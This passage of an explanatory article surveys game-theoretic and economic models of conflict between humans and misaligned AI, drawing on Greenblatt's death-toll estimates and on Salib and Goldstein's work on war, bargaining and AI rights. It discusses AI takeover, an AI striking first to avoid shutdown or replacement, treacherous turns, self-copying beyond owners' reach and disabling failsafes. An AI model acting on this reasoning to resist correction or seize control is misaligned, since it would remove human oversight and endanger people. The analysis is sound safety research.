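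The calculation reverses if killing makes the AI less likely to win. Mass killing would unite people against it and reveal its intentions. The AI might do better to gain control gradually and keep human allies while they were useful. In the comments on Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt pointed out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and suggested that the same would be true of AI takeovers. Others objected that coup leaders want a living population to rule, whereas an AI doesn't need one. Greenblatt answered that dictators who live off mineral wealth don't need many citizens either, but a critic replied that even they have to avoid the sanctions that follow a massacre. Sanctions wouldn't deter an AI that had no use for trade.

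A weak AI needs people to run power stations and make computer chips. Until it has enough robots to do this work, killing everyone would eventually shut it down too. The most dangerous period may therefore be when it no longer needs human labour but can't yet be sure of defeating human resistance. If it becomes secure against that resistance before it has enough robots, this period never occurs.

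Even then, the AI might gain little by killing everyone. If an attack on armies and governments gives it most of the advantage it needs, hunting down the survivors would add almost nothing to its chances of winning and may distract it from more useful work. Wanting to win a war may therefore be a more plausible reason for an AI to kill billions of people than to kill everyone.

### Estimates of the death toll

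Several people have tried to estimate how likely a misaligned AI would be to cause human extinction if it had already taken over. These estimates don't measure the danger from AI as a whole. For example, if someone thought a takeover had a 20% chance, a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover would add only 5 percentage points to their overall estimate of extinction.

Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths at about 50%. Another commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* estimated a 50% chance that the AI would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance in that case that it would kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33% likely. The commenter later lowered the estimate for more than 99% of people dying to 20%, and put the chance that more than half die at 40%.

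Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research are more detailed, though he calls them low-effort and very speculative. He expected about 50% of people to die on average and put the chance of extinction at about 25%.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |
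| The takeover itself | No figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures in the last row apply only if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. Greenblatt estimates that everyone dies in a quarter of cases and that an average of 35% of people die in the rest, so an average toll of 50% doesn't mean that half of humanity is the most likely death toll.

Industrial expansion accounts for most of the extinction risk, and Greenblatt's figure for it comes from a short chain of guesses. He gave an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He first put the chance that such a motive would fail at 20%, then lowered it to 15% because the AI might have a strong motive instead. People are therefore safe from industrial expansion in 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, of cases, which leaves a 28% risk. He rounded this down to 25% because some AIs might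 not want to expand quickly.

In a later comment on Redwood Research's notes, he became somewhat less optimistic. He now gave a 35% chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of all people, and a 25% chance that it would lead to something like extinction. He gave a 35% chance that the AI itself would care enough to spare people, and a 75% chance that someone else would offer it enough in return for sparing them, provided that the AI was open to such deals and nobody offered more for a different outcome. The other party might be an alien civilisation that the AI met later, or one that it never met. Philosophers call the second kind of deal acausal trade, where each side keeps its half of a bargain because it predicts that the other will do the same.

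If those two chances were independent, the AI would have at least one of the motives in about 84% of cases, close to the original 85%. But Greenblatt agreed that they are correlated, and the 75% depends on conditions that may not hold, so the true figure should be lower. Most of the reassurance comes from the outside buyers. Without them, the chance of a motive falls from 85% to 35%, and the chance that people are not safe from industrial expansion rises from 28% to about 70%.

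Soares accepts that an AI might save recordings of people's brains and sell them to aliens. He doesn't think this answers people who ask why the AI would kill them, because they are usually asking whether it would leave them alone.

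## Would humans and AIs fight when both would lose by it?

A moderate-power AI might be destroyed in a war with humans, whereas an AI that has already won can treat killing people as a matter of small gains and losses. The humans fighting a moderate-power AI could also lose everything, so both sides would usually do better at peace. States are often in the same position and sometimes fight anyway. Political scientists have identified several reasons why, most of which could apply to humans and AIs.

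### A game in which attacking always pays

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) treat humans and AIs as two players in a game. Each chooses once whether to attack the other or leave it alone, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives their payoffs, with the humans' first.

| | AI attacks | AI keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
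| **Humans keep the peace** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by keeping the peace. If the AI keeps the peace, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is therefore the dominant strategy for humans, and also for the AI, since its payoffs mirror theirs. Both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by keeping the peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium. Saklakov reached a similar conclusion in a different way, claiming that no peaceful equilibrium exists.

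The exact numbers don't matter, only their order, which follows from four assumptions:

- A successful attacker gains, because it gets the resources its victim would have used.
- Attacks destroy things. The two players have 6,000 between them at peace and 5,000 after a one-sided attack.
- Striking first is an advantage, so it is better to attack than to be the one defending.
- A war in which both attack destroys the most, and leaves only 2,000.

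A human "attack" here means anything that keeps the AI from pursuing its goals, including shutdown, retraining and total control, so a routine business decision can count as one. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, and that the law lets the owner delete the first AI. The owner could do this without being hostile to the AI or afraid of it.

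An AI attack is anything that stops people from pursuing their goals, and Salib and Goldstein assume that either side would try to make its victory permanent. An AI that killed one chief executive to avoid shutdown would still have to face everyone else. That seems right for killings, but the table leaves out quieter moves, such as an AI copying itself beyond its owners' reach.

### When fear is enough

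Salib and Goldstein say that some of their conclusions depend on the payoffs, and that other games might fit. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. When they lower the payoff for a lone attack from 5,000 to 3,999, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. It stops being one when a lone attack yields less than the 3,000 available at peace.

Suppose a lone attack pays only 2,500, perhaps because the war would wreck much of what the winner wanted, and nothing else changes.

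| | AI attacks | AI keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 2,500, 0 |
| **Humans keep the peace** | 0, 2,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Now neither side has a dominant strategy. Each prefers peace if the other keeps it and prefers to attack if the other attacks, so this is an assurance game with two equilibria, mutual peace and mutual attack. The best choice depends on q, the probability that the other side will attack. Attacking is better if:

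1,000q + 2,500(1 − q) > 3,000(1 − q)

This holds when q is above one-third. A player that would never start a war against a peaceful opponent should therefore start one if it thinks the chance that the opponent will attack is above one-third.

The threshold depends on how bad it is to be caught unprepared. If defeat meant extinction, humans might value a surprise attack on them at −9,000 and a mutual war at −4,000. They should then attack if they thought an AI attack was more than about 9% likely. If defeat meant a comfortable confinement worth 800, and mutual war was worth 1,000, the threshold would be about 71%. An AI that wanted to avoid a human attack would therefore gain by convincing people that it would spare them if it won.

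Confinement could even be better for people than war. If it were worth 1,500 to them, they would do best to give in to an AI that was certain to attack. If an AI that gave in to humans also got 1,500, and a lone attacker still got the original 5,000, the result would be a game of chicken. This game has two equilibria in which neither side randomises. In each, one side attacks and the other submits, so people might lose control without a fight.

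Fear can start a war even if each side is probably peaceful. Suppose each side believes there is a 20% chance that the other will attack no matter what, a 15% chance that it is nervous and will attack if it sees more than a 9% risk of being attacked, and a 65% chance that it is ordinary and will attack only if it sees more than a one-third risk. A nervous side sees at least a 20% risk, so it attacks. That raises the risk to 35%, which is just enough to make an ordinary side attack too. Two ordinary sides would therefore go to war although neither wanted to.

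The strategist Thomas Schelling called a spiral like this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, reports the political scientist Robert Powell's answer that no such dynamic exists between rational adversaries. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a violent equilibrium is a weak explanation of war when the same game has a peaceful one that everybody prefers, because it leaves unexplained why the players would end up in the violent one.

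That is a fair objection if both sides know each other's payoffs. Even then, the usual rules for choosing between equilibria conflict in the game with the 2,500 payoff. Peace gives both players a higher payoff, but attacking has the higher expected payoff for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or keep the peace. If the sides don't know each other's payoffs, the objection is much weaker. The spiral in the example begins with a real 20% chance of facing an aggressor, and it is hard to see how people could rule that out for an AI whose goals they can't inspect.

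### Why not make a deal?

Neither table lets the players negotiate. Fearon argued that a theory of war has to explain why the two sides fail to negotiate a deal. Both know beforehand that war brings losses, so they should be able to agree on something like the expected result without fighting. It isn't enough to answer that nothing stops them from fighting, or that each expects to gain more than it loses, because both would gain more from a suitable deal.

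In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this bargaining model to AIs of roughly human ability. The two sides divide a pot of resources, which might include computing power and energy. If they fight, the winner takes whatever the war hasn't destroyed. With even odds and 20% of the pot destroyed, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot from war. Any peaceful split that gives each side 0.4 or more is at least as good for both as war.

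More generally, let p be the AI's chance of winning and d the fraction that war destroys. War is worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humans. A deal can work if the AI's share is between:

p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

Goldstein's text gives the upper end of the range as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is the smallest share humans would accept. The most they would give the AI is the remainder, 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). With even odds and d at 0.2, the AI's share can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. If the AI has only a 30% chance of winning, the range is 0.24 to 0.44. The range is always d wide, because d is the share that fighting would destroy and a deal would save.

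Both sides could also gain from a deal in Salib and Goldstein's original game. Mutual attack leaves each side with 1,000, and peace produces 6,000 in total, so any division that gives each side more than 1,000 is better for both than mutual war. But no division removes the temptation to strike first, because each side would need 5,000 and there is only 6,000 to share.

The same thing can happen in the bargaining model. If whichever side strikes first wins 65% of the time, each side can expect 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 from a surprise attack, and no split of the pot gives both sides that much. Powell stresses that both sides would still prefer some deals to war. These deals fail because neither side can trust the other to keep them, which is called a commitment problem.

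### Disagreeing about who would win

Deals can also fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If war would destroy a fifth of the pot, and the AI puts its chance of winning at 70% while humans put it at 30%, each side expects war to give it 56% of the original pot on average. No split gives both of them that much. With this level of destruction, a deal is possible only if the AI's estimate of its chance is at most 25 percentage points higher than the humans' estimate. If war would destroy more, a deal would be possible even with a larger disagreement.

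Goldstein considers disagreement about who would win unusually likely between humans and AIs. Scores on AI tests don't show how likely an AI is to win a war. The two sides have never fought, so there is no record to learn from, and weapons that work on people may do nothing to software. Some people may also assume that an AI will always be docile. If they put its chance of winning at zero, they won't offer it more than 20% of the pot, and the AI will fight if it thinks its chance is above 25%.

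Much of this uncertainty affects both sides, however, and shared ignorance doesn't cause war. Two sides that both guess they have a 50% chance of winning can divide what is at stake as easily as two that know it. Fearon holds that disagreement between rational opponents must come from private information, together with a reason to misrepresent it. Otherwise they could compare what they know and settle on the same estimate. Goldstein goes further, suggesting that AIs and humans may analyse the same data differently, so that sharing facts would not resolve their disagreement.

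An AI could have important private information, such as a list of security flaws that nobody else has found. Suppose it knows whether its chance of winning a war is 30% or 70%, while humans think the two equally likely. If war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, a weak AI would accept a 0.24 share of the total and a strong one would insist on 0.56. If humans offer 0.56, they avoid war for certain and keep 0.44. If they offer 0.24, a weak AI accepts and they keep 0.76, but a strong AI fights and they can expect 0.24. The low offer leaves them with 0.5 on average, so they do better to make it and accept a 50% risk of war. The higher offer is better only if they think the AI is more than about 62% likely to be strong.

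The AI can't convince people that it is strong just by telling them, since a weak AI would say the same thing to get the bigger share. It could prove its strength by revealing a flaw it planned to exploit, but people would then repair the flaw.

Powell doubts that private information can explain long wars, because fighting shows each side what the other can do. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually understood each other's strength well. He also thinks private information gives an odd account of the Second World War in Europe, since Britain grew more certain of what Hitler wanted and fought because it was unwilling to concede that much. A war between humans and AIs that began with a misjudgement might therefore end in a deal fairly soon, unless the two sides also had a commitment problem.

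### Power that grows after the deal

AIs are likely to become stronger, so a deal that suits an AI today may not suit it later. Suppose humans would have a 70% chance of winning a war now, but in a year the AI will have improved so much that it would have a 70% chance of winning, and the odds will stay the same after that. The resources at stake yield 1 unit of value a year, and war would permanently destroy 20% of them. Both sides have a discount factor of 0.9 per year.

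If humans fight now, they expect 0.56 a year, which is worth 5.6 in total. If they wait, the AI can give them at most the whole pot this year, which is worth 1. From next year the AI will be able to get 0.56 a year by fighting and won't accept less, so humans will get at most 0.44 a year. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96, so humans do better by attacking now.

The AI would rather avoid this war, because it expects only 0.24 a year from fighting now. It would gladly promise never to take more than 0.4, and humans would gladly accept their 0.6. But after a year the AI would have a strong incentive to break the promise, and both sides know that. This is Fearon's explanation of preventive war, in which a declining power attacks a rising one while it still can. The rising power can see the attack coming and may strike first. Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's bombing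 of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

Powell shows that when the two sides care enough about the future, the declining side will prefer war if the increase in its rival's chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, is greater than d, where d is the share of the pot that war destroys. If war destroys 20% of the pot, an increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough. The speed of the change also matters, because a slowly rising power can keep the peace by taking less than it could while it is weak. For example, if the AI's chance rose from 30% to 70% by two percentage points a year, with the same discount factor, it could take about 10% of the pot in the first year, 40% in the twentieth, and 56% each year after that, and neither side would ever gain by attacking.

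Goldstein gives reasons to expect sudden changes instead. Some abilities have appeared abruptly as developers trained models with more computing power, and AIs that improve other AIs could speed up progress further. But unlike Sparta, which feared the growth of Athens, humans are building the rising power themselves, so they could decline to train the next model. If competition between companies or countries makes that impossible, the commitment problem that leads to war is partly a problem among humans.

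An AI about to be replaced by a model with different goals is also a declining power, so it has the same reason to fight early as the humans in this example.

Powell describes another way for peace to fail, even if the balance of power doesn't change. Deterring an enemy takes resources every year. If humans and an AI each had to spend 15% of the pot on defence for as long as the other remained a threat, an equal split would leave them with 0.35 each, less than the 0.4 that a war ending the threat for good would be worth. Permanent monitoring of powerful AIs might take few resources, but if it took many, it would reduce the value of peace in the same way.

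### Bargaining over an off-switch

Some deals change the balance of power. Goldstein compares them to a deal over high ground such as the Golan Heights, where whoever gets the territory also gets a military advantage. A deal to install an off-switch would also shift the balance. Suppose an AI with an even chance of winning a war accepts an off-switch in return for 0.45 of the pot, and the switch reduces its chance to 5%. War is now worth 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 to humans, who get only 0.55 under the deal. Humans would now gain by breaking the deal and fighting, so the AI would have been unwise to agree.

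The AI's actual position would be worse than in this example, because pressing a switch destroys almost nothing. The deal was possible only because fighting caused losses, and humans with a reliable switch would avoid most of theirs.

A right to self-improvement causes the same problem in reverse. If permission to improve itself raised the AI's chance of winning from 50% to 90%, war would be worth 0.72 to it, and it would no longer accept half the pot. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, since even a limited right to improve would give the AI more power.

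A small enough change might be tolerable, though. If a partial off-switch, covering only some of the AI's computers, reduced its chance of winning from 50% to 40%, war would be worth 0.48 to humans, so they would still do better to keep the deal that gives them 0.55. The danger is that they would then keep asking for more partial switches.

Some disputes may be hard to settle by compromise because the thing in dispute can't be divided. For example, an AI either has a working off-switch or it doesn't. Fearon accepted this as a possible cause of war but found it less convincing than the others, since the sides can usually offer something else in exchange, take turns, or draw lots. Powell argues that it isn't a separate cause at all. If war would destroy 20% of the prize, two equally strong sides should both prefer to toss a coin for it, because each would have the same 50% chance of winning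 and the winner would get all of it instead of 80%. But an AI that lost the toss would have to let people install the switch, and it would have as much reason to resist as it had before.

### Fighting without shared limits

Enemies at war often observe limits, such as sparing cities or not using nuclear weapons. Such limits could determine whether a war between humans and AIs ended in confinement or mass death. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as another assurance game. Each side gets 0.4 if both observe limits and 0.1 if neither does. If only one observes them, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side should fight without limits if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will.

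Schelling argued that enemies find such limits without negotiating, by settling on something that stands out to both of them. If people have to name the same positive number without talking to each other, they tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons can play this role. Goldstein calls these focal points and fears that many of them would be missing between humans and AIs:

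- An AI may have no civilians. If any copy can join the fighting, people have nothing equivalent to spare in return for the safety of their own civilians.
- It may have no territory, so there is no border at which both sides could stop. Its data centres may be inside human cities, and people might be unable to attack them without killing the residents.
- Existing agreements sort weapons by what they do to humans. A ban on biological weapons would protect people and might do nothing for an AI.

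Tit for tat has the same problem. Each side responds to the other's last act with an equivalent one, which requires some way to tell which acts are equivalent.

The lack of symmetry seems to be an obstacle, but an AI would have things to lose. It needs chips and electricity, and it may care about particular copies or stores of data. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing a price list, which here might match each human city with a cluster of the AI's computers. He also suggests clearly separating civilian AIs from military ones, or giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica.

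### Are there really two players?

All these models treat "humans" as a single player, but Salib and Goldstein point out that a company that shuts down an AI gets the benefits while most of the risk falls on others. For example, a company might gain 10 by replacing a misaligned AI, with a 1% chance of provoking an attack in which the company would lose 100 and everyone else would lose 100,000. The company expects to gain 9, so it goes ahead, even though humanity as a whole should expect to lose about 991. Humans might therefore start a fight that a single player with the same information would avoid.

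They defend the simplification by arguing that the law coordinates people. If an AI resisted a lawful shutdown, the police and perhaps the army would take the owner's side, so a dispute with one company could become a dispute with everyone. This helps explain how humans could attack together, but it is less clear how they could jointly promise not to. Suppose 20 companies and governments could each set off such a conflict, and each has only a 3% chance of doing so, independent of the others. The chance that at least one will is 46%, well above the one-third at which the AI in the assurance game should strike first.

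People also have conflicts with each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to countries racing to build a superintelligence, and argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds. Salib and Goldstein add that two hostile groups could each build an AI that faithfully served its own side, and the AIs would be in conflict without being misaligned. An AI in a divided world could look for human allies, and might need to defeat far fewer people than the models assume.

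Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that the first AI as capable as a person will be a single player, because copies that have identical goals and can coordinate are in effect one decision-maker. The first such AI might also draw investment away from others. The investment argument is weaker, since a company that falls behind in a race often has more reason to spend.

Goldstein suggests that different AIs could learn to act together by first going on strike at the companies that use them, then pooling money in digital currencies, and later setting up police forces to protect themselves from people and rogue AIs. They wouldn't need a state to wage war, since most wars today are civil wars and loosely organised AIs could fight as guerrillas. He argues that his analysis applies equally to one powerful agent, a swarm of copies or a union of different AIs.

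That seems more accurate for fighting than for making peace. A group of AIs can do great damage without a leader, but people who want a deal need to know that whoever agrees to it can control the other AIs. Goldstein suggests building AIs that think in very different ways, so they find it hard to unite. He cites Schelling's example of a mob of twenty that fails to overpower a man with six bullets because its members can't coordinate. Such AIs would be less likely to win a war, but also less able to guarantee peace.

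### When one side is sure to win

In the bargaining model, the weaker side can expect a smaller share of the pot as the odds become more uneven. If the AI is certain to win, humans expect nothing from a war, and the AI expects 1 − d, where d is the share of the pot that the war would destroy. The AI might still concede up to d to avoid the damage. If it had a 99% chance of winning and a war would destroy 1% of the pot, it would insist on at least 98%, leaving humans between 1% and 2%.

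A small share might be enough for humans if the total resources are large, since keeping people alive takes only a tiny fraction of the sun's energy. But the AI has a reason to concede that share only while it would lose at least as much by attacking. If it could win without any losses, d would be zero and the range would shrink to a single point, where the AI gets everything. Human survival would then depend on whether the AI cared about people or had some use for them.

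People who expected to lose could try to keep d high. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a retreating army burning its own crops. They suggest an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt an AI badly but people only modestly. The system would have to survive the AI's attempts to disable it beforehand, and people would have to be confident it wouldn't trigger by mistake.

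In the model, people also have no reason to offer anything to a very weak AI if it has no chance of winning and they can switch it off without losing anything. If the AI expects to become much stronger, it has a motive for a treacherous turn. People would then have to decide whether to act while they were still likely to win, and they might not know how long they had.

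## Could trade or legal rights make peace pay better?

In the prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein describe, a successful attack yields 5,000 and peace yields 3,000 for each side, and the game is played only once. Trade could produce gains every year that peace lasts, and over time these might add up to more than an attacker could seize. An AI with no concern for people might then leave them alive, and perhaps fairly free, because it profited from their work. But trade protects people only while they can sell the AI something it can't get more cheaply by replacing them.

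### What a thief loses by taking everything

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that wants paperclips and doesn't care about human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy it or steal it. Thompson then weakens the humans' position step by step.

If people can punish theft, the AI pays for its zinc as long as it believes they would punish it for stealing. Suppose a theft costs them 100. If recovering the zinc and cutting the AI's electricity costs them 30, they will do it, so the AI expects this and buys. If it costs them 150, they do better to put up with the theft, so the AI steals.

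A superintelligence might be too strong to punish. Thompson next supposes that equally strong AIs rule neighbouring territories, and that people can move some of their production between them. If the local AI takes everything, people leave, and it gets less in every later year. It may do better to take a moderate amount so that they stay. This requires a rival that takes less, which Thompson assumes, and it stops working if the AIs agree not to compete.

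If one AI rules everywhere, nobody can leave, but the AI can gain from everything people will produce. Suppose they produce 100 units a year. If the AI seizes it all, it gets 100 once, and people then have no means or reason to produce more. If it takes 40 a year and has a discount factor of 0.9 per year, the payments are worth 40/(1 − 0.9) = 400 in total.

Thompson compares this AI to an autocrat who taxes people instead of robbing them. Let S be what the AI gets in the year it seizes everything, s what it can seize in each later year, T the yearly tax and δ the discount factor. Taxing is at least as good as seizing if:

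δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

In the example, s is zero and the AI needs a discount factor of at least 0.6. If people kept producing 20 each year after the seizure and the AI took that too, it would need at least 0.75.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. But patience also depends on what the AI could do with the goods while it waits. If it can double its industry every two months, 100 units seized today become 6,400 within a year. If it instead collects a tax of 40 today and another 40 a year later, it ends up with 2,600. While such growth lasted, even an AI that expected to live forever would gain more by seizing everything now.

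The same reasoning applies to slavery. Thompson notes that an AI that owned people would give them food, health care and education if this raised their output, and would avoid torturing them if torture lowered it. This would give people some protection against pointless cruelty, but they would still have lost control of their future.

In the worst case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs each have weak control over the same people. People then produce just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing, and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. If the extra zinc is worth 60 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 45, it will pay if it values zinc delivered later at least three-quarters as much as zinc delivered now. A less patient AI ignores them, and they stay poor. The AI in this model can trade with people, steal from them or ignore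 them, but it can't force them to work by threatening to hurt them, as slaveholders have done when people refused.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't impose credible sanctions, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is short-sighted.

That list leaves out what else the AI could do with the land. If machines on the same land would produce 500 units a year, they are worth 500/(1 − 0.9) = 5,000 to the AI, compared with 400 from taxing people. Even if clearing the land and building the machines took two years, they would be worth 0.9² × 5,000 = 4,050. Patience protected people when their output was all the AI could get, but here it makes the AI more willing to wait for the machines. The machines wouldn't have to be as productive as people, because the AI keeps everything they make and only 40 of the 100 units that people make. If replacing people cost nothing,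 machines that produced 41 units a year after running costs would be enough.

Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people and so has little reason to steal from them. Its industry might still harm them, and Thompson suggests they could pay it to stop. But if they had nothing the AI wanted, it is hard to see what they would pay with.

### A right not to be deleted

Salib and Goldstein want to change the law before moderate-power AIs arrive. Threats of punishment alone would achieve little, because an AI that already expects people to delete it has nothing more to lose. So Salib and Goldstein ask which rights would give it something to lose.

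The most obvious legal right to give an AI is the right not to be deleted or retrained. The AI's owners could still make it work for their goals all day, which Salib and Goldstein call exploitation. The table shows the payoffs, with the humans' first.

| | AI attacks | AI obeys |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans exploit the AI** | 1,000, 1,000 | 3,500, 1,500 |
| **Humans leave it alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

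Humans do better by exploiting the AI whatever it does, and an exploited AI gets more by obeying (1,000 for attacking, 1,500 for obeying). The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for humans to exploit and the AI to obey, and there is no war. But if humans left the AI alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by obeying, so treating it more kindly would put them in danger.

The peace is also fragile. It works because the right gives a peaceful AI 1,500 of the 5,000 that humans would otherwise get by attacking it. If a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, no transfer would work for both sides. The AI would still need at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, leaving humans with at most 2,999. Humans would then prefer to leave the AI alone for 3,000, and it would attack.

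Even where the payoffs favor peace, people always have a reason to repeal the right, because they provide everything the AI gets from it. An AI that expects them to repeal it faces the original dilemma again.

### One big fight or many small bargains

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. The contract that matters most, a promise not to destroy each other, would be worthless, because after a breach there might be no courts left and nobody to sue. But courts can enforce small bargains. People might trade an AI computing time for a vaccine, for example, and whoever cheated would owe damages. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue prevents people from extorting it by threatening to wreck its computers.

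The next table gives the payoffs from one such exchange.

| | Without a court | With a court |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep the bargain** | 3 each | 3 each |
| **One keeps it and the other cheats** | 0 for the honest side, 5 for the cheat | 2 each |
| **Both cheat** | 1 each | 1 each |

Without a court to enforce bargains, cheating is the dominant strategy for both sides, so they don't trade. Enforcement makes keeping the bargain the dominant strategy instead.

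A payoff of 3 is trivial next to the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack happens only once, and the two sides can trade again and again. After 1,667 exchanges each of them has 5,001, and the choice between war and trade looks like this:

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

This is an assurance game, so mutual attack is still an equilibrium and fear could still start a war. Salib and Goldstein think people could reduce that fear by granting the rights early. Weak AIs are easy to exploit, so people who gave them rights would be giving up an advantage and showing that they meant to keep trading.

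The calculation ignores discounting, and Salib and Goldstein say that including it would in general just require more exchanges. More exchanges are enough only if the players are very patient. With a discount factor of γ per exchange, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − γ), which is below 5,000 unless γ is at least 0.9994. If the two sides trade once a day, the AI has to value a payoff a year away at about 80% or more of the same payoff today. If they trade once a month, the figure rises to more than 99%. Billions of exchanges a year would make this condition much easier to meet, so the outcome depends on how much trade is worth each year compared with what the AI could seize.

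The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with a total of 5,000, however much it has already earned. In a three-round version in the article's appendix, each round of trade gives each side 4, and an attack on a peaceful opponent leaves the attacker with 10. Both sides trade because three rounds give them 12 each. But if the AI could keep the 8 it had earned in two rounds and then attack, it would have 18. The prize for attacking should also grow over time, since trade makes both sides richer. So an AI has a reason to keep the peace only as long as it expects enough profit from future trade, whatever it has earned in the past.

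There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trade. They also cite an experiment in which letting Israelis trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks made them more likely to vote for peace. But neither finding involves a group that had stopped needing the other.

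### Would people have anything left to sell?

An AI that was better than people at everything might still gain by hiring them, because of comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Her accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer would give up $500 of legal work to do the return herself, so she hires the accountant.

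An AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to repair its computers, even if it could do the repairs better itself, because it can't search for primes with the chip time it uses to steer a repair robot. As it gets better at finding primes, it loses more by doing anything else, so the case for hiring people could become stronger.

Whether trade gives an AI a reason to keep the peace depends on what the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips, so an AI that is short of chips can employ them and pay them in things it has plenty of. But people can't live without energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let them starve. They suggest that a more powerful AI might solve its energy shortage, perhaps with nuclear fusion, and then be short of chips instead. But it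 might become short of energy again if it used its new supply to make more chips, which would need energy to run. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith, whose argument Salib and Goldstein build on, makes a similar exception for cases where energy can be turned into computing power, because an AI could then benefit from starving people in order to run more AI.

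Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on. If a repair worker saves the AI 10 units of energy a day, the AI will pay 8, but the worker can't survive on 8 if food and housing take 15. Something like this happened to horses. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out that all of them could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage was too low to cover their feed.

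Unlike horses, people own property. Mohseni cites the economist Robin Hanson's view that people could live on income from their property if everyone accepts the law. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce the law against a much stronger AI. If another AI enforces it, people depend on how much that AI cares about them.

An AI might also replace people with better trading partners. It could design repair robots that needed no food and never went on strike, and then trade with whoever ran them. Trade would still produce gains, but people would no longer share in them.

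*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* explains that a deal makes sense only if the other party behaves better when it gets an offer and responds to whether the promise is kept. Some people doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans, since humans don't trade with ants, but the comparison is a poor one because people meet both conditions and ants meet neither. Horses are a more worrying comparison, because they did useful work in return for food and people still replaced them.

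Mohseni turns these worries into a formula. An AI and humans bargain over a fixed stock of resources. The AI could produce a fraction θ of its full output without people, and they could destroy a fraction γ of that full output if bargaining failed. An AI that cares nothing for people will let them have at most this share of the resources:

1 − θ + γ

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a tenth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI can produce 80% of its output alone and can't be hurt by people, they can get up to 20%, which is enough. If it can produce 95% alone, they can get at most 5%, which leaves them worse off than if nobody had built it, even without a war. If they could also destroy 8% of its output, the limit would rise to 13%, which is enough. But the same amount of damage becomes a smaller share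 of the AI's output as that output grows.

People may get much less than the limit. If several groups can sell the AI the same service, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. In Mohseni's model, a group can bargain for more only if it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as a coalition that owns all the chip factories. Everyone else then depends on how that group treats them.

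### Would rights help an AI prepare an attack?

An AI with a bank account could buy computers, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein answer that in many cases this would make no difference. People could still control a truly low-power AI if it had money, and a high-power AI could defeat them even if it had no rights. Salib and Goldstein think a moderate-power AI without rights is practically certain to attack soon, so in the worst case rights would delay the war. They concede that the delay could be harmful if the AI used it to become high-power.

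Whether granting an AI rights makes people safer depends on how likely war would be without those rights. Suppose people would have a 50% chance of losing a war against the AI now. Rights would keep the peace for good in 60% of cases, but in the other 40% the AI would grow until it was sure to win. Granting rights then reduces the chance of defeat from 50% to 40% if war is otherwise certain, but raises it from 15% to 40% if the chance of war is otherwise only 30%. The case for rights is therefore much stronger in a prisoner's dilemma than in an assurance game where both sides are fairly trusting.

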